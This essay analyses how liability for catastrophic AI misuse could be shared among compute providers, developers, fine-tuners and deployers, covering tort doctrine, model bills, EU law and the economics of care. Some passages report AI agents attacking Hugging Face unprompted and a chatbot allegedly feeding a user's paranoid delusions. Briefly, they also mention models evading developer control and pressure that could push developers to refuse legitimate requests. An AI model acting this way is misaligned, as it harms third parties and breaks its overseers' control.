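# Joint liability across the AI supply chain and the deterrence of catastrophic misuse

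## The AI supply chain and the main ways to share liability

Joint liability makes several parties liable for the same loss, so a victim who cannot collect from one may collect from another. Courts have long applied it to car crashes and polluted land. Legal scholars now debate whether to apply it to the firms that together produce and run AI systems when someone uses one of those systems to kill a great many people or do billions of dollars of damage. Part of the appeal is that victims would get paid. A more ambitious claim is that firms might start checking one another's work if they stood to pay for one another's mistakes. But they might instead treat the liability as a business cost and shift it among themselves.

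### One model, four kinds of firm

Few AI systems come from a single firm. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, describe an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One organisation trains a large language model, a second adapts it for the app, and two hospitals supply the data for the adaptation. Four kinds of firm handle the model behind an app like this, and together they make up the AI supply chain.

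The AI supply chain starts with chips. Training a leading model takes an enormous amount of computing power, which developers generally rent through the cloud. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* names Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle as the dominant companies in that market. Firms that rent out chips or cloud capacity are called compute providers. They still have a role after training, because the finished model needs chips every time someone uses it.

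The developer is the firm that trains the original model. A model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which start out more or less random. A program gives the model the beginning of a sentence, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this over much of the text on the internet. The resulting model is good at continuing text but not much else, so the developer trains it further to follow instructions, solve problems, and refuse some requests, such as those for advice on making weapons. The finished model isn't specialized for one industry, so a hospital, a law firm and a software company can all use the same weights.

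A fine-tuner is a person or firm that changes what an existing model does by training it further. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes two firms that fine-tuned OpenAI's models on their own legal data and sold them to attorneys as assistants for drafting documents and managing litigation. How much control the developer has over a fine-tuner depends largely on how the model is released. In a closed release, the developer keeps the weights and the fine-tuner works through the developer's interface, so the developer can cut off access if something looks wrong. In an open release, the developer posts the weights online for anyone to download. Ramakrishnan points out that a person with modest technical skill can then train the safeguards away, and that the developer cannot take the weights back.

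The last firm in the chain is the deployer, which offers the model to users inside a product or service. For the doctors' app, the deployer is the company the clinic signs up with.

In practice, one firm can fill several roles in the supply chain. A cloud company may also train models and sell applications, and OpenAI is a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of a chatbot. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to map the relationships among about 9,700 organisations, and describes the result as more a network with loops than a chain. The terms for these roles also vary. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's AI Act calls the developer a "provider" and uses "deployer" for what the paper would call the user. Under the same Act, a downstream firm that substantially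 modifies a high-risk system counts as its provider, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), so some fine-tuners take on a developer's duties.

A harder problem for any court is separating the contributions once they have been combined in a model. Hopkins and colleagues compare fine-tuned models to a blended soup rather than to Lego bricks, which keep their shape when separated, because nobody can easily tell from the final model which contribution produced which behaviour. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) considers a case where one company supplies the data, another trains the model, a third fine-tunes it, a fourth deploys it and a user then causes harm. It concludes that proving each company's proportional contribution is difficult under existing doctrine.

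### What counts as catastrophic misuse

Catastrophic misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause mass casualties or billions of dollars in damage. Two American states have written a similar threshold into law. California's statute on advanced AI models (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. New York uses the same definition (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

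The statutory definition only partly overlaps with catastrophic misuse. California's includes a model evading its developer's control, which can happen without any malicious person. It covers cyberattacks only where the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so it might exclude clear misuse, such as a criminal directing a model step by step through an attack on a power grid. It also excludes the risk from information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere.

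Ramakrishnan finds no successful AI-assisted biological attack in the public record, but reports that OpenAI described its models in February 2025 as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and said in June 2026 that one of them could now do so. For a sense of the sums involved, Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States.

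### The legal terms

Whether a firm owes anything depends on the standard of liability. If a warehouse's acid tank bursts over a neighbour's land, the owner is liable under negligence only if it failed to take reasonable care, perhaps by skipping inspections. Under strict liability, it must pay even if it took reasonable care. Ramakrishnan regards ordinary negligence as the only kind of tort liability (liability for wrongful injury, as opposed to broken contracts) that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law.

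How the liable parties divide the damages is a separate question. Suppose a road accident costs the victim $1 million, and a court finds a haulage company 90 percent responsible and a road contractor 10 percent. Under several liability, also called proportionate liability, the haulage company owes $900,000 and the contractor owes $100,000. If the haulage company is bankrupt, the victim does not recover the $900,000.

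Under joint and several liability, the victim may recover the whole $1 million from either of them. The law firm Kennedys writes in *The consequences of being even 1% liable* that many defendants in American accident cases wrongly believe their liability is limited to their own percentage share.

A contractor that has paid the full million can seek contribution, which is the right of a party that has paid more than its share to recover the excess from the others. Here the contractor could claim $900,000 from the haulier. But the haulier has no money, so the claim is worthless and the contractor, rather than the victim, bears the loss.

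The rules vary considerably by jurisdiction. The Uniform Contribution Among Tortfeasors Act of 1955, a model law that many American states have adopted in whole or in part, divides liability equally, so three liable defendants would each bear a third, according to Open Casebook's *Uniform Contribution Among Tortfeasors Act (1955)*. Georgia has several liability with no right of contribution, according to a 2020 survey by the law firm White and Williams. The American Law Institute (2000), in its volume on apportioning liability, describes two compromises. One is joint and several liability with reallocation, in which the parties that can pay divide a bankrupt party's share in proportion to their own responsibility. The other is a hybrid in which the type of liability depends on whether a defendant's percentage of responsibility passes a threshold.

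A firm is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages it owes. A start-up with $5 million loses the same $5 million whether it causes $50 million in damage or $500 million, so liability beyond what it can pay does not deter it.

### Three designs that sound alike

"Collective liability" can refer to at least three different arrangements, and evidence about one may be poor evidence about another.

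Joint and several liability, applied to the AI supply chain, falls on firms that each contributed to the harm. Every firm that pays has trained, altered, offered or run the very model that the attacker used. Most of these firms also do business with one another, and so have contracts in which they could demand precautions. (A fine-tuner that downloaded open weights may have no dealings with the developer beyond accepting a licence.)

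Residual liability is a duty on other firms to cover the part of a loss that the responsible firm cannot pay. Friedman proposes it for frontier AI firms, which build the most capable models. If one of them caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the others would cover the rest, each in proportion to its riskiness. A formula might estimate riskiness from computing power, model size and AI revenue. Friedman models this on the state guaranty associations that insurers belong to, which step in when a member becomes insolvent. Under this design, the responsible firm is known, and the firms that cover the rest are competitors that did not contribute to the harm.

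A collective sanction is a penalty on every member of a group for what one member did, typically because the authorities cannot identify or reach the culprit. A teacher imposes one by keeping the whole class after school because nobody will confess. In AI, suppose investigators trace an attack to an anonymous fine-tune of an open model but cannot find out who made it, so the government fines every company that hosts fine-tuned models. Most of those companies will have had nothing to do with the attack, and the fines need not go to the victims. The designs can blur in practice, since a government might well call a levy on the whole industry "residual liability" while using it to punish. But they make a firm pay for different reasons: because it supplied the weapon, because its competitor went bankrupt, or because nobody could find the person responsible.

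### A $60 billion case

To illustrate the differences, suppose an attacker uses a fine-tuned model to cause a $60 billion loss, a little under half of Friedman's figure for Katrina. The developer can pay $40 billion, the fine-tuner $50 million, the deployer $1 billion and the compute provider $100 billion. A court holds all four liable and assigns them 40, 40, 10 and 10 percent of the responsibility, in that order. Real percentages would be far more contestable, for the reason Hopkins and colleagues give.

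Under several liability, the developer pays the $24 billion it owes, and the compute provider pays the $6 billion it owes. The fine-tuner also owes $24 billion but has only $0.05 billion, and the deployer owes $6 billion but has only $1 billion. The victims recover $31.05 billion. They do not recover the other $28.95 billion, of which the fine-tuner owed $23.95 billion and the deployer $5 billion.

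Under joint and several liability, the victims recover all $60 billion, most easily by collecting it from the compute provider, which then seeks contribution from the rest. The provider gets $24 billion from the developer, $0.05 billion from the fine-tuner and $1 billion from the deployer. It is left bearing $34.95 billion, almost six times its own share.

| Amounts in $ billion | Share owed | Can pay | Bears under several liability | Bears under joint and several liability, victims collect from compute provider | Bears under joint and several liability with reallocation |
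|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 24 | 40 | 24 | 24 | 40 |
| Fine-tuner | 24 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Deployer | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Compute provider | 6 | 100 | 6 | 34.95 | 18.95 |
| Victims' unpaid loss | | | 28.95 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows what happens if the court reallocates the missing $28.95 billion between the two firms that still have money. The developer's share of responsibility is four times the compute provider's, so it would take on another $23.16 billion, for a total of $47.16 billion. It has only $40 billion, so it pays that and the compute provider covers the rest. Victims receive the same amount under both versions of joint and several liability, but reallocation takes all of the developer's money, while the other version leaves it with $16 billion.

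These results depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the court assigns no share of responsibility to the attacker. If it assigned the attacker half and halved everyone else's share, several liability would yield only $16.05 billion, assuming the attacker has no assets to collect. The second is that the compute provider is liable. If the court found it not liable, the other three parties could pay at most $41.05 billion under any rule, and joint and several liability would no longer fully compensate the victims.

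Residual liability might not cover the shortfall either. The developer can pay its several share in full, but the fine-tuner and the deployer cannot pay theirs. The developer's rivals would therefore owe something only if the scheme covered the debts of small downstream firms as well as those of frontier developers.

Joint and several liability gets the victims their money here, but it makes the compute provider pay $28.95 billion for the insolvency of two other firms. Its defenders would reply that this is intended, because a firm facing such a bill has a reason to care who fine-tunes and deploys the models that run on its chips. They hope for peer monitoring, in which members of a group check and discipline one another because they share the cost of a failure. Whether this deters misuse depends on whether sharing the loss would lead these firms to monitor one another, and whether their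 monitoring would stop people from misusing the models.

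## When the law makes a firm pay for someone else's misuse

The $60 billion example rests on a large assumption, that the court would hold all four firms liable. Joint and several liability increases what a liable firm may have to pay, but it doesn't affect a firm that isn't liable. If the court had found only the fine-tuner liable, the victims would have collected its $50 million, less than a tenth of one percent of their loss, under any rule for sharing damages. A compute provider has reason to worry about the other firms' debts only if a victim could win a case against the provider itself.

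A lawsuit against a firm for someone else's misuse is hard to win when the harm comes through a crime. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, calls it "unsettled" whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm (quoted in Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

### What a victim has to prove

A victim suing a firm for negligence must show that the firm owed a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm was foreseeable enough for the firm to be held liable. Each of these is harder to prove when a criminal misused the firm's product to cause the harm.

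American courts usually recognise a duty not to endanger people by one's own conduct, but no general duty to protect strangers from criminals. Training and selling a model is plainly a developer's own conduct, while a compute provider that never asks what its customer is running looks more like a bystander. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun makers did not owe people shot with illegally obtained handguns a duty to market and distribute their guns more carefully. The judges worried about the huge number of possible plaintiffs and about how remote the makers were from the shootings, and an AI firm could raise both points.

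The duty of care also limits which losses victims can recover. Negligence law seldom compensates purely economic loss, such as the sales a shop loses during a week-long blackout. Such losses could make up most of the damage from a cyberattack on a power grid. Ramakrishnan argues that courts should extend the duty to economic and emotional injury where a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing.

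Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*) that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove breach by showing carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, while the industry is still working out what careful practice looks like. The firm would hold most of the evidence. Ramakrishnan would ease the problem by borrowing the "malfunction doctrine" from product liability, which sometimes lets a victim prove a defect from the nature of the failure alone. Anat Lior, another law professor, gave Axios the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light, where a court can infer fault without examining the software. The doctrine works less well for misuse because the model may not have visibly failed. It might give the same correct answer about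 virology to a student and to a terrorist.

Causation can depend on how much the model helped. Suppose an attacker had a 4 percent chance of success without the model and a 10 percent chance with it. If the attack succeeds, the probability that it succeeded because of the model is (10 − 4)/10, or 60 percent, which meets the civil standard of "more likely than not". If the chance without the model had been 6 percent, that probability would be 40 percent, and the victim would lose. So for the victim to prove causation, the model must have more than doubled the attacker's chances, assuming it never spoils an attack that would otherwise have worked.

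The victim must also show that the missing precaution would have prevented the harm. A compute provider that failed to check a customer's identity can argue that the attacker would have rented chips elsewhere, but a developer can't argue that the attacker would have used another model if no other model could have helped.

### When a crime breaks the chain

A superseding cause is a later act that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. Courts once treated most deliberate crimes as superseding causes. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a crime does not relieve a firm of liability if the risk of that crime made the firm's conduct careless. For example, a landlord who leaves the lobby lock broken cannot escape liability for a burglary by blaming the burglar, because the lock was meant to keep burglars out.

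An AI developer seems to fit the rule well, since its safeguards exist to stop misuse. But much depends on how specifically a court describes what the firm should have foreseen, and courts reached different results in two cases about mass murder.

In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), victims of the Oklahoma City bombing sued the companies behind the ammonium nitrate in the bomb. They alleged that the manufacturer had sold explosive-grade material as fertiliser, and pointed to earlier bombings that used similar ingredients. A federal appeals court still held that the companies could not have foreseen the attack and that the bombers' crime was a superseding cause, so the case never reached a jury.

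Five years later, in the litigation over the September 11 attacks, a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss claims against the airlines and Boeing. The plaintiffs argued that Boeing should have designed a stronger cockpit door. The judge thought that hijackers breaking into a cockpit and a crash killing people on the ground could be foreseeable, even though nobody had carried out an attack quite like this one.

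AI developers are probably closer to Boeing than to the fertiliser companies, because they test whether their models can help with weapons, publish some of the results, and train the models to refuse. Plaintiffs would obviously cite OpenAI's statements about biological threats at trial. This gives firms a reason to test less, so that there is less written evidence against them, though a court could treat the failure to test as careless in itself. The compute provider is more likely to resemble the fertiliser companies, because it supplied a general input several steps away from the misuse and probably knew little about it.

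A firm that loses on foreseeability will still ask the jury to put most of the responsibility on the attacker, but juries don't always agree. After the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, a jury assigned 68 percent of the fault to the Port Authority, which owned the building and had left its garage open to the public despite warnings, and 32 percent to the bombers. New York's highest court threw out the verdict in 2011 because it held that the Port Authority was immune as a government body, an immunity AI companies don't have.

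### The lawsuits so far

Axios counts a dozen lawsuits alleging that OpenAI's ChatGPT contributed to wrongful death, mental distress or a "dangerous public nuisance". The suits most informative about the supply chain involve one or a few deaths, not an attack on the scale of catastrophic misuse.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had been talking to a chatbot. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court let a product liability claim proceed against the chatbot's developer. It also let claims proceed against Google, partly on the theory that Google had helped integrate its own models into the app and so resembled the maker of a defective component. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the theory. The case also did not involve a third party who used the chatbot to commit a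 crime.

In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman, sued OpenAI and Microsoft after her son, a ChatGPT user, killed her and himself. The Associated Press described it as the first suit to tie a chatbot to a homicide. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT fed the son's paranoid delusions about his mother, and that Microsoft approved the model's release although it knew OpenAI had cut short the safety testing. The claim against Microsoft is relevant to joint liability because it would hold one firm liable for failing to stop another. But the case differs from terrorist misuse because the estate says the chatbot helped create the son's motive. A terrorist already has a motive and asks the chatbot only for the means, so the terrorist's own choice accounts for more of the resulting harm.

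A Canadian case is closer to deliberate mass harm. The family of a girl wounded in the February 2026 shootings in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, sued OpenAI the next month. The company had banned the shooter's account the previous year over violent content but had not told the police. American lawyers would compare the case to *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California decision that therapists may have to protect a person whom a patient has threatened. The family can point to what OpenAI knew about one user, so it doesn't need to show that the company could foresee shootings in general. If such claims succeed, courts will have to decide whether failing to monitor users is a defence, because a firm that monitors closely will know things that a less watchful firm won't.

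More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios. About 1,000 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to, so OpenAI cannot blame a criminal user. Much recent legislation responds to such agents, and a law written for them may do little about people who misuse a model on purpose.

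### The ARCH Act

The most explicit attempt to make AI firms pay for catastrophes is the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, a model bill for state legislatures to adopt. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, released it in July 2026.

The Act applies after at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, for which it sets no minimum figure. Deaths and injuries can add up over twelve months across all of a developer's models, so 100 deaths in separate events could qualify.

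The Act imposes strict liability by declaring the development, training and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity, the legal category that covers blasting. The victim no longer has to prove carelessness or a defect. The Future of Life Institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), argues that victims cannot prove these things because they cannot see the records of training and safety decisions, which are kept inside a few labs.

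The victim must still prove that the harm was "caused by" a frontier model, and the Act has no clause stating that a user's crime leaves the developer liable. It does rule out the defence that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. The institute clearly means to cover misuse, since its summary gives the example of a model that helps to develop a bioweapon. Precedent also supports this reading. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves broke into an explosives store in Alaska and blew it up to hide the theft, and the state's supreme court held the store's owner strictly liable for the damage to nearby buildings. A legislature could still strengthen the draft by adding a sentence stating that a user's crime does not end the developer's liability.

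All the frontier developers whose work contributed to the model are jointly and severally liable. They include the developer of the base model, any developer that substantially improved it, any that released the weights, and the developer of any model from which another firm "distilled" the harmful one. Distilling usually means training a new model on an older model's answers. The text has no exception for distillation without permission, so a lab whose competitor copied its model might share the liability unless it could show that its contribution was too remote.

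**Contribution.** A developer that pays can recover from the others in proportion to their causal contribution. The court considers what each added to the model's capabilities, how each shaped its deployment, and how close each was to the harm. Suppose developer A posts its weights online, developer B spends heavily on improving them, and an attacker uses the result to cause a $60 billion loss. A court puts A's share at 30 percent and B's at 70 percent, but B has only $20 billion. If the victims collect everything from A, A can claim $42 billion from B but will get only $20 billion. A therefore bears $40 billion of the loss, although its share was $18 billion and it may never have dealt with B.

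Under the Act, a developer that releases weights is strictly liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm from any deployment or derivative for five years after the release. The main clause has neither the foreseeability requirement nor the five-year limit, and the Act doesn't explain how the two clauses fit together. Read on its own, the main clause could still apply in year six. If the limit does end liability, the weights will still be in circulation and as useful to an attacker as before.

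Deployers, distributors, end users, universities and suppliers of tools are exempt, and so are compute providers that don't direct or materially shape the model. The exemptions don't cover a firm that belongs to the same corporate group as the developer and shares its management. Exempt firms remain liable under other laws.

Most fine-tuners are outside the Act as well. The chain includes only frontier developers, and a frontier developer must develop, maintain or control a frontier model and have conducted a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. The Act puts this figure in brackets so that a legislature can change it. A standard estimate of training operations is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments on which the model trains. By that estimate, fine-tuning a model with a trillion parameters on ten billion tokens would take about 6 × 10²² operations,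 less than 1/1,600 of the threshold. Removing a model's safeguards can take far fewer.

In the original $60 billion example, only the developer would be liable under the Act. It would pay all of its $40 billion, leaving the victims $20 billion short, while the compute provider would keep its $100 billion. The victims would recover more than the $31.05 billion they received under several liability among the four firms. But joint liability has no effect here, because no other firm is liable alongside the developer.

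The institute justifies the exemptions by arguing that downstream firms have little ability to test or fix the underlying model, while developers use contracts to push liability onto them. This argument is persuasive for a clinic that buys a transcription app, but much less so for a firm that deliberately fine-tunes the model to remove its refusals.

### A companion bill that reaches further

The Future of Life Institute's second model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), makes developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable when a defective model causes harm, with no minimum number of deaths. "Distributor" includes a firm that hosts a model or fine-tunes it for resale. A compute provider that offers the model through its cloud would therefore be covered, though one that only rents out chips might not be.

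The ARCH Act's definition of a frontier developer requires both the large training run and development or control of a frontier model. The companion bill's definition is otherwise the same but requires only one of the two, so a small fine-tuner that controls its own version of a frontier model could qualify.

Wider coverage comes with a heavier burden of proof. The victim must show that the model was defective and that each defendant's conduct was a proximate cause, which again raises the question of how the criminal's own act affects liability. The bill helps by listing factors for the court to consider, including whether the safeguards were reasonably robust against jailbreaking (tricking a model into answering) and removal through fine-tuning. If a developer cannot produce its safety records, the court may assume the worst about whatever they would have covered.

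A developer can shift the manufacturer's liability to someone who substantially altered the model only if it proves that it could not reasonably have foreseen the change and that the change was the proximate cause of the harm. Routine fine-tuning doesn't count as a substantial alteration, and neither does any modification that the developer should have known its release would enable. The developer of an open model would therefore struggle to shift liability to someone who trained away its safeguards, because the practice is well known in the field.

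### Proposals in Congress

On 1 October 2026, the day after a hearing on "rogue" AI, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes separate tests for operators and developers. Operators would face civil and criminal liability if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. Developers would face the same liability if they lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack. The test for developers is close to negligence, and easier to prove than the "reckless design" that Hawley had described beforehand, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

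The proposal applies to makers and users, and it covers some deliberate misuse, since a person who sends an agent to break into a bank is an operator. It is limited to hacking, so it does not cover a biological attack. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that the law professor Paul Ohm made a broader proposal at the hearing, recommending strict liability for both developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident causes death or serious physical injury. Ohm also warned that criminal hacking laws often require proof of intent, a test written with human offenders in mind.

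Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, short for Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct, followed on 7 October as a discussion draft. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when their agents cause harm, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, another discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer newsletter, December 2026). If a model follows an attacker's instructions exactly, its developer could argue that the rule doesn't apply because the user intended the result.

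A right to sue the developer doesn't determine how a developer and a deployer would split the damages. The most interesting federal text on that question is U.S. Congress' older *AI LEAD Act*, which has separate sections on developers and deployers. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, deployers could be liable for misuse or unauthorised modifications, but could ask the court to dismiss them from the case if the developer is available and solvent. Deployers would then matter mainly when the developer can't be made to pay, so a deployer that builds its product on a model from a developer with no money may have to compensate the victims itself.

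### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union has already legislated for joint liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems and cloud-based software, as a product, and it holds manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness.

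When two or more businesses are liable for the same damage, the victim can hold them jointly and severally liable. A business that has paid can then pursue the others under national law. As an exception, a larger manufacturer that builds a small software company's work into its product can agree by contract to give up its claim against that company.

A deployer that sells an AI product under its own name counts as a manufacturer. A developer is liable as the maker of a component if its model made the deployer's product defective. A fine-tuner becomes a manufacturer when it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and makes the result available to others. Where product-safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment,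 and creates a new hazard or raises the risk. A developer that foresaw the removal of its safeguards may therefore find it harder to shift liability to the fine-tuner.

The compute provider's liability is less certain. The directive counts a digital service as a component if the product needs the service to perform one of its functions. A cloud service that runs a model might meet that test, but the provider would be liable only if the service itself was defective.

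The directive is clearer than American negligence law about misuse by criminals. A third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, and the preamble gives the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity weakness. The victim must still show a defect, meaning that the product lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. It is unclear whether people are entitled to expect a model to withstand a determined terrorist. A chemistry textbook does not become defective when a poisoner uses it, and the preamble states that information is not a product. Victims would therefore do better to argue that the model's safeguards failed than that its answer was dangerous.

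The directive's larger gap for catastrophic misuse is in the kinds of loss it covers. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that they do not use professionally. The directive does not cover purely economic loss or property used exclusively for professional purposes. After an attack on a power grid, an injured patient or a family whose appliances burned out could sue under the directive, but the utility could not recover the cost of its turbines, and a factory could not recover the value of its lost output. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which would protect a hobbyist who posts a fine-tuned model online.

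The table shows how far each regime reaches.

| Regime | Developer | Fine-tuner | Deployer | Compute provider | Is liability joint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US negligence law | If careless and the crime was foreseeable | Same test | Same test | Same test, but hardest to meet | Depends on the state |
| ARCH Act | Yes, without proof of fault | Only if itself a frontier developer | Exempt | Exempt | Yes, among frontier developers |
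| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Yes, if the model is defective | Yes, if it resells the model | Yes | If it hosts the model | Yes |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Yes, for hacking | Unclear | Yes, if it operates the agent | Unclear | Unclear |
| CLAIM Act draft | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Yes, for unintended actions | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
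| AI LEAD Act | Yes | If it is also a deployer | Yes, but may seek dismissal if the developer can pay | Unclear | Unclear |
| EU directive | Yes, if the product is defective | If the modification is substantial | If it sells the product under its own name | Possibly, as maker of a component | Yes |

### The case for shielding developers

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the White House on AI, would move the law in the opposite direction. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes that governments license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers. Developers could choose whether to join, and those certified would be protected from tort liability for their customers' misuse unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The private body could withdraw protection from a developer that broke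 the rules, and the government could revoke the licence of a body that ignored violations.

Ball thinks AI companies are already subject to the law. *How Should AI Liability Work?* (2025), a Foundation for American Innovation essay in the same debate, rejects the idea that AI escapes liability because it is software. Ball worries that without the shield, judges and juries would make AI policy one lawsuit at a time, after the harm and without much technical expertise. Specialist bodies could update their standards faster than courts or legislatures, and the shield gives developers a reason to submit to them.

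Congress gave gun makers broader protection in 2005. The statute blocks most lawsuits against them over crimes that other people commit with their guns, and they don't have to earn a safety certificate first. A federal AI framework that The Fulcrum describes would likewise not hold developers responsible when a third party misuses their tools. The White House has since become more open to liability, but Eastland reports that supporters of liability there want to rely on existing law, which is least settled on whether a firm is responsible for someone else's misuse.

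Ball's plan does address one weakness of liability, which is that it fails to deter judgment-proof firms. An auditor can insist on precautions before any harm occurs, even if the developer couldn't pay damages.

Shielding a certified developer from liability can leave victims with little compensation, because the developer is both the easiest firm to sue and able to pay a large part of the loss. If the developer in the $60 billion example has a certificate and its 40 percent share disappears, the fine-tuner, the deployer and the compute provider would pay $7.05 billion between them under several liability. If the court then decided that the compute provider was too remote to be liable, the total would be $1.05 billion, even if the other two firms were jointly liable for everything.

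A certified developer also has less reason to install a cheap new safeguard it discovers between audits, since it wouldn't be liable for ordinary carelessness anyway. Private auditors competing for developers' business may also be lenient to win it, as credit-rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis. Ball answers that the government can revoke the auditors' licences, but to spot a lenient audit, a regulator would need much of the expertise that his plan assumes governments lack.

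Under the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill, by contrast, following the law or the industry's standards does not by itself defeat a claim, so a developer can never be certain that it has done enough. This could push developers to refuse legitimate requests from biologists and security researchers. A legislature could take a middle course by treating a certificate as evidence of reasonable care, which a victim could try to rebut. It could also make the audits compulsory, and then it would not need the immunity that Ball offers to get developers to volunteer.

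## How shared liability changes care and monitoring

Making several firms liable for a catastrophe improves safety only if it changes how they spend their money. A firm can spend on its own care, as a developer does when it trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, or on making sure another firm takes care. Economists have worked out in detail how liability affects the first kind of spending, mostly for polluters, builders and doctors. The second kind involves the same calculation, but the firm must also be able to notice what the other firm is doing wrong and get it to stop.

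### How much care a firm chooses

Suppose that firm *i* spends *xᵢ* a year on care. The chance of a catastrophe that year, *p*, depends on what all the firms spend, and a catastrophe would cause a loss *L*. The expected yearly cost to society is the firms' spending plus the expected loss:

*x₁* + *x₂* + … + *xₙ* + *p*(*x₁*, *x₂*, …, *xₙ*) × *L*

This total is lowest when each firm keeps spending until its last dollar of care reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar:

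−(∂*p*/∂*xᵢ*) × *L* = 1

Here ∂*p*/∂*xᵢ* is the change in the chance of catastrophe when firm *i* spends one more dollar on care. It is negative because care makes a catastrophe less likely.

A firm that bears only a share *sᵢ* of the loss counts only that share of the benefit, so it stops spending earlier, when

−(∂*p*/∂*xᵢ*) × *sᵢL* = 1

A firm with a 40 percent share, for example, stops when its last dollar still saves society $2.50.

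Suppose the $60 billion loss from the earlier example has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, and every $100 million one firm spends on care cuts that chance by two-fifths, from 1 percent to 0.6 percent, then to 0.36 percent. The best amount for society is about $219 million a year, which brings the chance down to 0.33 percent. A firm with a 40 percent share of the loss would spend only about $40 million and leave the chance at 0.82 percent. A firm with a 10 percent share would spend nothing, because its first dollar of care saves society about $3.06 but saves the firm only 31 cents.

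### Why shares that add up to the loss fall short

A court can't solve this by changing the shares. A firm will spend the right amount only if it expects to owe the full $60 billion after a catastrophe. Two or more firms can't each owe that much if their payments must add up to $60 billion.

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, proved that when people produce something together and split the proceeds, and their pay can depend only on total output, no way of dividing that output gives every member a reason to work as hard as would be best for the team. The proof has to cover complicated payment rules, including ones with sudden jumps. Border's (2004) lecture notes, also titled *Moral hazard in teams*, explain the idea behind the proof.

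The same argument applies to liability. In a simple example, four firms are taking the ideal amount of care, and any of them could save about $10 million by cutting corners. Doing so would raise the expected loss by about the same amount, because the last dollar of care was only just worth spending. Nobody can tell which firm cut corners, so the rule has to make each of the four pay at least $10 million more to deter whichever one is tempted. That requires $40 million in extra payments, but there is only $10 million of extra loss to divide.

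Joint and several liability doesn't escape the problem. Each firm is liable for the whole loss, but the victims can collect the $60 billion only once. Landes and Posner (1980), in *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors*, observed that before an accident, the rule effectively sets each party's probability of being the one to pay. A firm with a one-in-four chance of paying everything has the same expected payment as a firm that is certain to pay a quarter.

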